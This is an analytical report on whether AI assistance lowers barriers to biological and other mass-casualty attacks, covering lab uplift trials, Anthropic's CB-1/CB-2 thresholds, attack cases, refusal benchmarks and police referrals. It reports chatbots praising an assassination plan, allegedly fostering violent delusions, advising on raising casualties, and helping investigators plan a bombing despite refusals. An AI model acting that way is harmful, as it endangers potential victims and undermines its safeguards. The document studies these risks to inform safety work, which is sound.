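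Far more people failed at a more technical core task, which required analysis and a correct choice of materials. The models often gave wrong answers about both. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Part of what stopped them was bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill, and better models could remove that obstacle. Hong and colleagues mention that newer models specialised in biology already make fewer errors of this kind.

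Low effort does not seem to explain the weak results. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, and heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than lighter users. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and many may not have known how to get useful answers. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

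A group of subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had also been too optimistic. They predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both what novices could do and how much AI would add.

The participants also had advantages a plotter would lack: a fully equipped laboratory, materials, hourly pay and no fear of arrest. Hong and colleagues divided the work into separate tasks, simplified some, and excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Rauf Ahmed's letters suggest that difficulty obtaining materials stopped him. The success rate of about 6% is therefore probably too high for novices working in secret, at least over the same period and with the same models.

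Zhang and colleagues tested many of the same models, so newer models cannot explain why their novices gained so much more. The participants and tasks also differed, but the most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues tested people at a computer rather than at a laboratory bench. A fourfold gain on written problems may mean a much smaller gain in practice.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide how to release a model before trials like these are finished. Anthropic bases its decisions on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

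CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Yazid Sufaat, who has a bachelor's degree, roughly fits that description, as do many of Hong's participants.

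CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-2 as the ability to stand in for rare expert talent, which the company considers the limiting factor in developing a new weapon. A model could therefore help a beginner a great deal and still fall short of CB-2 because it cannot do the work of an outstanding scientist.

| Model | Date | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
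| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Probably reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but a much less clear judgement than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |

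Anthropic can treat a threshold as reached without being sure that a model passes it. The company wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the lower threshold. Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had treated as passing out of caution, so the company treated it the same way and released it with filters meant to block dangerous help. This decision assumes the worse case and doesn't measure how many novices could now build a weapon.

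In June 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons. Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated tests related to CB-1, and the company treats it as reaching that threshold. If these judgements are right, this level of help is no longer confined to the largest and most expensive models.

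Anthropic had made a similar decision a year before. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the lower threshold, and the company added safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials in which people worked on acquiring a biological weapon had shown notable uplift and contributed to the decision. They also describe earlier trials of this sort as extremely small, with some 8 to 10 participants. Opus 4 was later one of the models available to participants in Hong's trial, who completed no more of the core work with AI than without it. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out significant help, and Hong's trial could not rule it out either.

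To judge whether a model has crossed CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who try to get useful work out of it and assess the results. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. Mythos 5.1 had also shown poor strategic judgement. In November 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2 either. According to the announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos.

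Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version covered assistance to expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called it a weakening, arguing that the new threshold is harder to reach and assumes that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

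He is right that the change matters. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that it did not reach CB-2. That judgement would have been much harder to defend under the old wording. The new wording has a rationale, since even a well-funded team may be unable to buy a specialist's judgement. But readers can now learn little from a "not over CB-2" finding about whether a model would speed up a team that already has experts.

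Outsiders can check only some of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent look at the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests may be the most realistic available, but they are slow. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 between April and November 2026, so the results of a trial of the same length could easily describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

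Comparing companies is difficult too. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that developers' thresholds differ substantially and often depend on private tests. They tried to derive common numerical thresholds for different risks, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to set one for biological risks.

### Does practical skill still protect?

Ouagrham-Gormley and others who think hands-on skill is still a barrier can point to Hong's main result. Models that beat experts on written tests made no clear difference to whether beginners finished the core laboratory work. The participants' preference for YouTube also suggests text is a poor way to teach what healthy cells look like or how to handle them.

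*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a deeper objection from Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, and Thorne. They argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly by talking in small expert groups, and that LLMs cannot currently learn from conversations nobody writes down. This fits reports from Anthropic's testers that Opus 5.5 relied on abstracts and misjudged the literature. The objection applies more strongly to CB-2 than to CB-1, because someone developing a novel weapon needs to know which claims at the edge of a field are sound, while someone copying a known weapon may need that judgement much less.

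Others argue that much tacit knowledge is only knowledge that nobody has yet put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers used LLMs to infer the reasoning behind experts' decisions and pass it on to novices. The study casts doubt on the idea that knowledge must stay with experts because they cannot explain it, although it concerned decisions rather than manual work and did not involve weapons.

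*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports an argument by the philosopher Budding that LLMs can have tacit knowledge in one technical sense. This is of little help in predicting attacks, because a would-be attacker still needs practice even if the LLM has such knowledge. Predictions depend instead on how much the LLM's coaching reduces the practice needed.

AI coaching could help an attacker a good deal if the model can watch the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI can already give tailored advice by video and audio while someone works, and can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. It reports that some experts therefore think AI makes developing a chemical or biological weapon somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Hong's participants could upload images, but the number they uploaded did not predict success at cell culture. Photographs sent after a mistake may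 be much less useful than a warning while the person is making it.

Automated laboratories and outsourcing could remove the attacker's need for hands-on skill. If a machine or a contractor does the physical work, the attacker needs only correct instructions, which AI is getting better at writing. Hong and colleagues say their results do not extend to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

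This would let an attacker substitute information for skill, but it would bring back some other filters. A contractor may refuse an order or report it, just as the microbiologist Sufaat approached in Indonesia refused to help. The attacker also has to judge whether the contractor did the work properly, which is the problem Shapiro describes between leaders and middlemen. Using a machine avoids the risk that a contractor will go to the police, but someone has to own, supply and maintain the machine, and its owner may notice what people use it for. Automation would most help attackers who already have legitimate access to a laboratory, but such people, like the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, may already have much of the skill.

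Researchers also disagree about AI tools built for biology, which design or analyse molecules. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world danger, and Brent and McKelvey, who consider it highly likely that AI will significantly help people develop biological weapons. Qureshi and colleagues examined ESM3, a protein-design model, and judged that it could make four of the seven steps to a biological attack easier. They call this judgement subjective and add that such tools are useful mainly to people with enough expertise. A chatbot could give a novice some of the missing knowledge, but the novice would still need a laboratory and materials.

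The evidence on mid-2025 models favors the view that the need for skill still protects against attacks. The case for this view is weaker for today's models, because wrong information was part of what held back Hong's participants, and Anthropic's protocol trial suggests that newer models make fewer serious errors. The skill barrier also looks lower than the older literature assumed, with or without AI, because many novices learned cell culture from the internet.

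### What result would decide it

Another trial like Hong's with current models would be a first step, but it would need more people. If about 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the trial would need a little over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their pilot testing had suggested that the tasks were easier, so they could not have expected to need so many.

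Hong's trial most obviously lacks a comparison with a human teacher. An experienced mentor should be able to pass on tacit knowledge, so without that comparison nobody can tell how many of the failures came from missing tacit knowledge and how many came from too little time. A trial on safe substitute tasks could assign novices to four groups: internet only, a current chatbot, AI coaching by live video, and an expert at their side.

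If the novices with live AI coaching did about as well as those with a mentor, and both did much better than the internet group, it would be hard to argue that the need for tacit knowledge still offers protection. If the mentored group did far better than both AI groups, the sceptics would be right about current models. If even a mentor made little difference, the barrier would be the need for practice, which better coaching of any kind would not quickly remove.

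To test the argument about automation, a study would need another group that could send instructions to a machine or a contractor instead of doing the work themselves. If this group succeeded about as often as trained scientists using the same service, a lack of hands-on skill would no longer hold back anyone who could get access to such a service. A separate study would be needed to test whether a real provider would accept a dangerous order or call the police.

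## AI and motivation, persistence and accomplices

Most of the attackers known to have used AI wanted help with guns, knives or homemade bombs, none of which needs a laboratory, so their cases are little help in understanding the skill needed for a biological weapon. They are better evidence of whether AI weakens other filters, such as loss of nerve, disorganisation and the need for accomplices, and whether it makes arrest more likely.

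### What attackers have used AI for

On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and a bomb in the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives and guns while preparing. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information, along with warnings. He had years of military training, so he could probably have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT.

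A few hours earlier, another man had driven a truck into a crowd in New Orleans, killing 14 people. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a study that also counts this as an AI case because the driver used AI-enabled smart glasses. According to the FBI, he had used them to film the area on an earlier visit, which he could have done with any small camera.

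*Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article in CTC Sentinel, lists more cases from 2025, and others have followed.

| Case | Use of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Bomber died, four people injured |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Months of research, help with a manifesto | Three pupils injured |
| Long Island, New York, June 2025 | Alleged help with seven homemade bombs | Arrest |
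| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Months of conversations about mass violence | Eight killed, at least 25 injured |
| Montreal, Canada, August 2026 | Alleged help with planning a school attack | Arrest |

AI probably did not decide the outcome of the 2025 cases. An analysis from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) found no case, among those then public, in which AI provided a capability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. The Palm Springs bomber researched explosives with a chatbot, but prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with chemicals. The Pirkkala attacker, a 16-year-old, used a knife, which takes very little research.

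The Tumbler Ridge case is harder to dismiss. Citing a Mother Jones investigation, Dupré (2026) describes ChatGPT advising the attacker on how to cause more casualties in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*. Such advice could increase the number of deaths even if the attack would have happened anyway. But school shooters had killed this many people long before chatbots existed, and nobody can know what this one would have done without ChatGPT.

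*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the link means only that AI featured in the case. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven plots involving AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

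In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) draw on their own database of plots and attacks from 2025 in which someone used AI for operational planning. They found that plotters used AI to learn, to picture the planned attack and to refine their tactics in conversation. The article appeared in Militant Wire, and Small Wars Journal republished part of it.

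Every case in the database involves AI, so the database cannot show what share of plotters use AI or whether those who do get further than the rest. A rise in cases could also simply reflect growing chatbot use in general, or police starting to search chat histories. To find out whether AI helps, researchers would need the same details about plotters who did not use it.

The known cases are still a small share of all plots. Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 plots and attacks in the United States in 2025, and Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) reports 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union that year. ICCT counted eleven plots over almost 22 months, fewer than a tenth of the 119 US and EU incidents in 2025 alone. The definitions differ, and police do not always find or disclose a suspect's chats, so the true share could be considerably higher.

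### Can a chatbot strengthen resolve?

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan wise. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

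Chail had wanted to attack the royal family before he started using the chatbot Sarai. He had already applied for military and police jobs that might have brought him close to them. The judge also accepted that he had become psychotic. Talking to it may have helped him stay determined, but his case is poor evidence that a chatbot can give a person the intent to kill.

Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* describes a lawsuit against Google over Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had been using the company's chatbot, Gemini, for shopping lists and travel plans. According to his father's complaint, within about two months he believed that Gemini was conscious, in love with him and a captive of federal agents. In September 2025 he went armed to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck he thought was carrying Gemini's body. The complaint alleges that he was to stage a catastrophic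 accident that would kill any witnesses. No truck came, and he killed himself three days later.

Google says that Gemini repeatedly identified itself as AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis line. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the chatbot created his violent intent as well as encouraging it, and he would not have been in any earlier count of extremists. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* argues more generally that AI is becoming part of the environment in which people form grievances and come to justify violence.

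Tests confirm that chatbots sometimes encourage violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had researchers pose as teenagers planning attacks. According to *Beyond Misuse*, eight of the ten chatbots typically assisted them and nine did not reliably discourage them. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that one platform actively encouraged violence in seven test cases. The researchers had no violent intent, so the tests could not measure how a real plotter would react.

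*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a CTC Sentinel commentary on Tech Against Terrorism's research, argues that a long exchange with a chatbot can "dissolve a hesitation" or make a plotter feel that someone takes his project seriously. This is conjecture, but hesitation does stop people. McCauley and Moskalenko were puzzled that anyone carries out an attack without comrades, and an approving chatbot could partly fill that role.

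A suicide bomber who backs out loses face with his comrades. A user would usually feel only weak pressure from a chatbot to carry out an attack, because he can close the app without losing face with anyone. The exception may be a user who is psychotic or believes the chatbot loves him, since he may feel that backing out would betray it.

Much of the British concern about chatbots radicalising people comes from a warning by Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law. Another GNET article examined the evidence for his warning because the warning might shape policy. The few known cases justify more research, but they cannot be used to estimate how many people chatbots push towards violence.

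### Can it keep a solitary planner organised?

Anders Breivik planned his own rests and rewards while he worked alone on his farm. A chatbot could do this planning for a less disciplined person. It could also divide a project into steps, track which ones remain and suggest what to do after a setback. If repeated failure wears down the will to attack, as Schuurman and colleagues suspect, such help could keep some plotters from giving up.

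There is no good evidence that it has done so. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites Finnish court records showing that the Pirkkala attacker used ChatGPT for research for nearly four months. The Tumbler Ridge attacker also talked to it for months. These cases show that an attacker may keep using a chatbot over a long period of preparation. They do not show that the chatbot kept him at it, because someone willing to spend four months on a stabbing may be persistent anyway. (The Finnish court found the boy not criminally responsible because of his mental state and ordered psychiatric treatment.)

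Talking to a chatbot could also take the place of carrying out an attack. Humam al-Balawi, the Jordanian doctor, wrote in praise of jihad for months without taking a step towards it, and other people might be satisfied by describing an attack to a responsive chatbot. Those people would not appear in a list of AI-assisted plots. Nobody has compared plotters who use chatbots with similar plotters who do not, so it is uncertain whether chatbots make plotters more or less likely to attack.

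### Can AI replace accomplices?

Some of an accomplice's work is desk work, such as research, translation and bookkeeping. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could take over much of it. People would still have to do the physical work, such as collecting materials, driving a truck or boarding an aircraft. The 9/11 plot, for example, needed men for all four aircraft, however well it was planned.

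Accomplices can also object, quarrel, withdraw or inform, and looking for them is risky, as the PIRUS-Plots figures on recruitment suggest. A plotter who got the same help from software would avoid those risks, and there would be nobody to refuse him, as the microbiologist in Indonesia refused Yazid Sufaat.

Group leaders might also benefit, since an AI agent, unlike the middlemen Jacob Shapiro describes, needs no salary and holds no grudge. But somebody has to check its work, and a leader without the relevant expertise could judge an AI's report no better than Ayman al-Zawahiri could judge Rauf Ahmed's letters.

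All this is conjecture. There is no evidence in any of the cases above that an AI agent did a job the plotter would otherwise have given to a person. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a handful of committed people with a laptop can now assemble capabilities that until recently required an intelligence service, but it names no violent group that has done so.

The best evidence on how a group uses AI comes from Nigeria, where AI gave people more to do. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, who told her that both factions used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning, secrecy and reviews of past missions. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that both set up AI units and taught their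 best people with a projector and a big screen. One commander said foreign instructors ran workshops.

A workshop may be a sensible use of manpower for a group that holds territory, but in a city with an effective police force it would be a risk, because everyone who attends can later describe it. Juelich's study, for example, depended on the accounts of 27 former members.

### Refusals

AI also adds filters that a plotter does not meet in a library. Commercial chatbots are supposed to refuse to help with violence. Tech Against Terrorism tested how often they refuse by putting almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, in a benchmark published on 1 July 2026. Each request was a single question in English, and the testers did not try again after a refusal.

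The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of cases, they began by refusing but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. (ICCT mistakenly describes this as a third of the models.) The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but a much smaller share of those about some simpler weapons.

Two of the 27 were open models (ones anyone can download) that someone had deliberately altered to stop them from refusing requests. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, excluding these two would raise the overall refusal rate only from 57% to about 61%, so they do not explain the poor result.

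*Guardrails Under Test* calls its figures a lower bound because a real user can keep asking. That is true of refusals, but the practical danger may be smaller than the figures suggest. The graders compared the models' answers with web search results, but did not test whether a novice could act on the answers. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, advice that looked good on paper produced no clear gain. The benchmark covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified.

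Refusals also proved unreliable in a later government test. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that all four chatbots helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

### Detection and reports to the police

A chatbot's refusal does little to hinder a plotter who can ask elsewhere, but a report to the police may end the plot. Telling a chatbot about a planned attack is a form of leakage, and the company that runs the chatbot may be more willing to call the police than the plotter's friends and relatives are.

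In 2026 a financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article, explains that an automated system flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers. OpenAI then reported him to the FBI, which alerted the local sheriff, and deputies arrested him about six days later. He had confirmed in some messages that the woman did not know about the threats, so without OpenAI's report, perhaps nobody would have warned her.

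A US man who told ChatGPT about his plan to kill someone was arrested after OpenAI reported him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The case involved one intended victim rather than a mass-casualty attack, but the same procedure applies to both.

OpenAI blocked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting but did not tell the police, as the Czech news site Novinky.cz reports in *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. British Columbia is now suing the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

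A warning might have saved eight lives, though this is far from certain. More than a quarter of the lone actors Schuurman and colleagues studied were suspected of terrorism while they were preparing, and most of the sample still carried out an attack. Blocking the account removed one source of help, but it also meant the company could no longer see what the attacker was planning, unless the attacker opened another account.

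OpenAI's published policy, as 박 describes it, allows a report when reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Requiring imminence doesn't suit mass-casualty plots, which can take months, but a much looser test would produce more reports than the police could handle. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 12.8% of the respondents who answered sensitive questions directly had expressed a desire to hurt others. At the same rate, ten million users would include about 1.3 million such people.

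The number of reports is far smaller. According to a company post relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The post does not include how many concerned planned attacks, how many led to an arrest or how many were false alarms.

Even an individual case can be hard to classify. In October 2026 police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude that he was about to shoot children at a daycare centre. He was charged with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that Interpol had flagged the conversation but does not say who alerted Interpol. Prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if the court released him. His lawyer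 called the messages a stress-induced diatribe that began when his client was trying to treat an ear infection. A database could record this case as a foiled mass shooting, although the man may never have intended one.

Reporting may also discourage people from talking. Huxiu raises the concern that users who fear surveillance, including some who need help, will censor themselves. American law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for deciding when to do so. OpenAI does not report users to the police for threatening to harm only themselves.

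A careful plotter can avoid the AI companies by running an open model on his own computer. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that he then has no account, nobody keeps a log, and no provider can withdraw his access. The largest open models need more computing power than an individual is likely to have at home, though someone else could host them. Plotters who work this way are less likely to appear in the lists of AI-assisted cases, many of which depend on chat records. The monitoring filter, like leakage to friends, therefore works best against impulsive or careless people and would probably miss someone as secretive as Breivik.

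### Can a chatbot talk someone out of it?

Some chatbots do more than refuse. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* quotes a refusal from the CCDH tests in which the chatbot pointed out that the user had moved from revenge on bullies to school stabbings, a map of a particular school and where to buy knives. It expressed serious concern about his intentions and listed places to get help.

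Nobody knows whether such a reply changes minds. Saajid Badat gave up his shoe-bomb plot at home with his parents, who could hold him to account the next morning, which a chatbot cannot do. But a chatbot is available at any hour, and a plotter may tell it things he would hide from his parents. Some plotters are ambivalent until the last moment, so even a reply that rarely works could prevent an attack.

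Researchers have begun to measure how chatbots reply to users vulnerable to radicalisation. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (dpsorg) describes a benchmark that simulates such users and scores each conversation against a rubric. The benchmark can identify chatbots that respond badly, but it cannot measure whether their replies would lead someone to abandon a real plot, because its users are simulated.

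OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations with users who fixate on violence, according to Bot Mutiny. That would deprive a plotter of companionship and advice, but it would also end any chance of dissuading him in that conversation. OpenAI says it is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on ways to intervene earlier.

### Efficiency or a larger change

Sceptics think AI changes little. *Guardrails Under Test* summarises a May 2026 article in the same journal, which argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform terrorism. The article also argued that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects AI to reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by lone actors, and also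 to strengthen counterterrorism.

*Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but concludes the opposite, because an open model that doesn't refuse requests is itself cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Terrorists' preference for such tools is therefore a reason to expect them to adopt it. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, take a sober view of the Islamic State's use of AI, but they too say that agencies should not overlook open models and rare extreme events.

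Klempner (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, and that AI is starting to close the capability gap. The first claim is hard to believe for attacks with vehicles, knives and guns, which need little skill and are still rare. It is more plausible for biological weapons, but the documented AI cases do not involve them.

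Juelich's research is the most serious challenge to the sceptics, and it appeared after the May article. Her interviewees described an organisation that used AI routinely. Ingram notes that the evidence is testimony rather than computer records and does not prove that the fighters became more lethal. One faction asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases. The Decoder reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram writes that they then took a base, so the advice may have helped. But few plotters elsewhere could lose 18 people and continue.

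Former members also told Juelich that the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI has remained conventional.

The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view that AI has rarely, if ever, given a plotter something he could not have found elsewhere. But they may be too quick to dismiss the risk of making plotters more efficient. Many of the filters that stop plots take time to work, so AI could weaken them by shortening preparation, even if it gave plotters no new capability. Nobody has measured whether AI-assisted plots move faster.

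### Grievances against AI

AI might also give more people a reason to attack. *Beyond Misuse* opens with two incidents from April 2026. A young man from Texas allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a petrol bomb, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn the building and kill anyone inside. He had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

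The article argues that such attacks may become more common as AI costs people their jobs, strengthens state surveillance and damages personal relationships. It emphasizes what it calls an accountability gap. When an automated system denies someone a benefit, it may be impossible to identify who made the decision, so the person harmed may target whoever is visible, such as an executive or a local politician. Physical sites such as power substations, cloud facilities and research laboratories are also possible targets. The article also warns about insiders, both workers displaced by automation and AI researchers who come to think their work is immoral.

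The argument has some historical support. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* compares the recent incidents with the machine-breaking riots of the Industrial Revolution, and Ted Kaczynski carried out his bombings in opposition to modern technology. But machine-breakers mainly destroyed property, and Kaczynski killed three people in 17 years. *Beyond Misuse* is a theoretical article that does not try to predict how much violence will occur, and two incidents in one week are too few to establish a trend.

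Not every attack over AI would be an additional one, because some of the people involved might otherwise have attacked for another cause, just as plotters who give up one weapon sometimes choose another. The pool of violent people grows only if AI angers some who would otherwise have stayed peaceful. Those people are likely to face the same attrition as everyone else, and most will do nothing. Insiders are the main exception, because they may already have the access and skill that other plotters lack.

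Many of the complaints about AI are also legitimate. *Beyond Misuse* warns that governments could make violence more likely if they treat opposition to AI as a sign of extremism, because comparable movements turned violent when people saw no lawful way to get redress. This fits Schuurman and Carthy's finding that non-violent extremists more often had a political party that represented some of their views than violent ones did.

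## How many more attacks follow when one filter weakens

To estimate how many more attacks AI might cause, a researcher needs to know how many people each filter now stops and what those people would do if they got past it. Polls, plot databases and laboratory trials give some idea of how many people are stopped. Estimates of what they would do next depend mostly on assumptions, and different assumptions can change the predicted number of attacks severalfold.

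### Multiplying the pass rates

Suppose N people intend a mass-casualty attack and face k filters. Then

expected attacks = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p₁ is the pass rate of the first filter, p₂ is the pass rate of the second among people who got through the first, and so on. Because each pass rate counts only people who have survived the earlier filters, the formula is exact even if the filters are related.

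Multiplying pass rates that come from different groups can give the wrong answer. If 20% of extremists could build a bomb and 20% could keep a plan secret, multiplying gives 4% who could do both, but the true share could be anything from zero, if no bomb-builder can keep a secret, to 20%, if the same people can do both.

If a filter with pass rate p disappears, its term in the formula becomes 1 and expected attacks rise by a factor of 1/p. Removing a filter that lets through one person in ten therefore multiplies expected attacks by ten, which is the most that weakening this filter can do. Raising its pass rate from 10% to 50%, for example, multiplies them by only five. These results assume that N stays the same and that the people newly let through are as likely to pass the later filters as those who would have got through anyway.

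The factor of five would be the same whether the other filters let through half of all plotters or one in a million. But the number of attacks it adds depends on those filters, and if they stop nearly every plotter, a fivefold increase adds almost none.

In PIRUS-Plots, the database of American plots, 27.9% of mass-casualty plots ended with someone using a weapon and another 8.3% failed at the attempt. If those failed attempts had also ended with someone using a weapon, the share would have been 36.2%, or 1.3 times as high. The increase is small because this filter is already weak. Of the 244 plots that the authorities did not foil, 188 (77%) ended with someone using a weapon.

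The effect on casualties could be larger, because only 61 of those 188 attacks killed or injured four or more people. If all 244 had done so, the number of mass-casualty attacks would have quadrupled. Better advice alone would not achieve that, because victims run away and police arrive.

Neither figure is a good guide to biological weapons, because the database seldom records that someone wanted one and gave up.

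### Why an average pass rate can mislead

The 1/p rule works when everyone in the group is alike. Real plotters differ, and a person who does badly at one filter may do badly or well at the next. Two invented populations show how much this affects the result.

In the first, 900 casual plotters and 100 committed ones must persist, have the necessary skill and carry out the attack, in that order.

| Invented numbers | Casual | Committed |
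|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| Persist | 5% | 60% |
| Have the skill | 2% | 20% |
| Carry out the attack | 20% | 70% |
| Expected attacks | 0.18 | 8.4 |
| Expected attacks without the skill filter | 9 | 42 |

Removing the skill filter raises the total from 8.6 attacks to 51, a factor of 5.9. Of the 105 people who persist, 12.9 (12.3%) have the skill, so an estimate based on the average pass rate would be a factor of 1/0.123, or 8.1. That estimate is too high because the filter had let through mainly committed plotters, who are good at carrying out attacks. Nearly half of the people it stopped were casual plotters, most of whom would have failed anyway.

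In the second population, the skill filter comes first and the committed people are the unskilled ones.

| Invented numbers | Others | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| Have the skill | 20% | 2% |
| Succeed at everything later | 1% | 42% |
| Expected attacks | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| Expected attacks without the skill filter | 9 | 42 |

Now attacks rise from 2.6 to 51, a factor of 19. The average pass rate of 18.2% would predict a factor of only 5.5. Both populations end at 51 attacks because they differ only in who had the skill to begin with. In each, some people have a 60% chance of persisting and a 70% chance of then carrying out the attack, or 42% overall, while for the rest the chances are 5% and 20%, or 1% overall.

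Removing a filter multiplies the number of attacks by 1/p times a correction, which is the later success rate of everyone who reaches the filter divided by that of the people who pass it. The correction is 49% / 67%, or about 0.73, in the first population and 5.1% / 1.45%, or about 3.5, in the second. The factor 1/p on its own overstates the effect of removing a filter when the people who pass it tend to be good at passing the others, as in the first population, and understates it when they tend to be bad at passing the others, as in the second.

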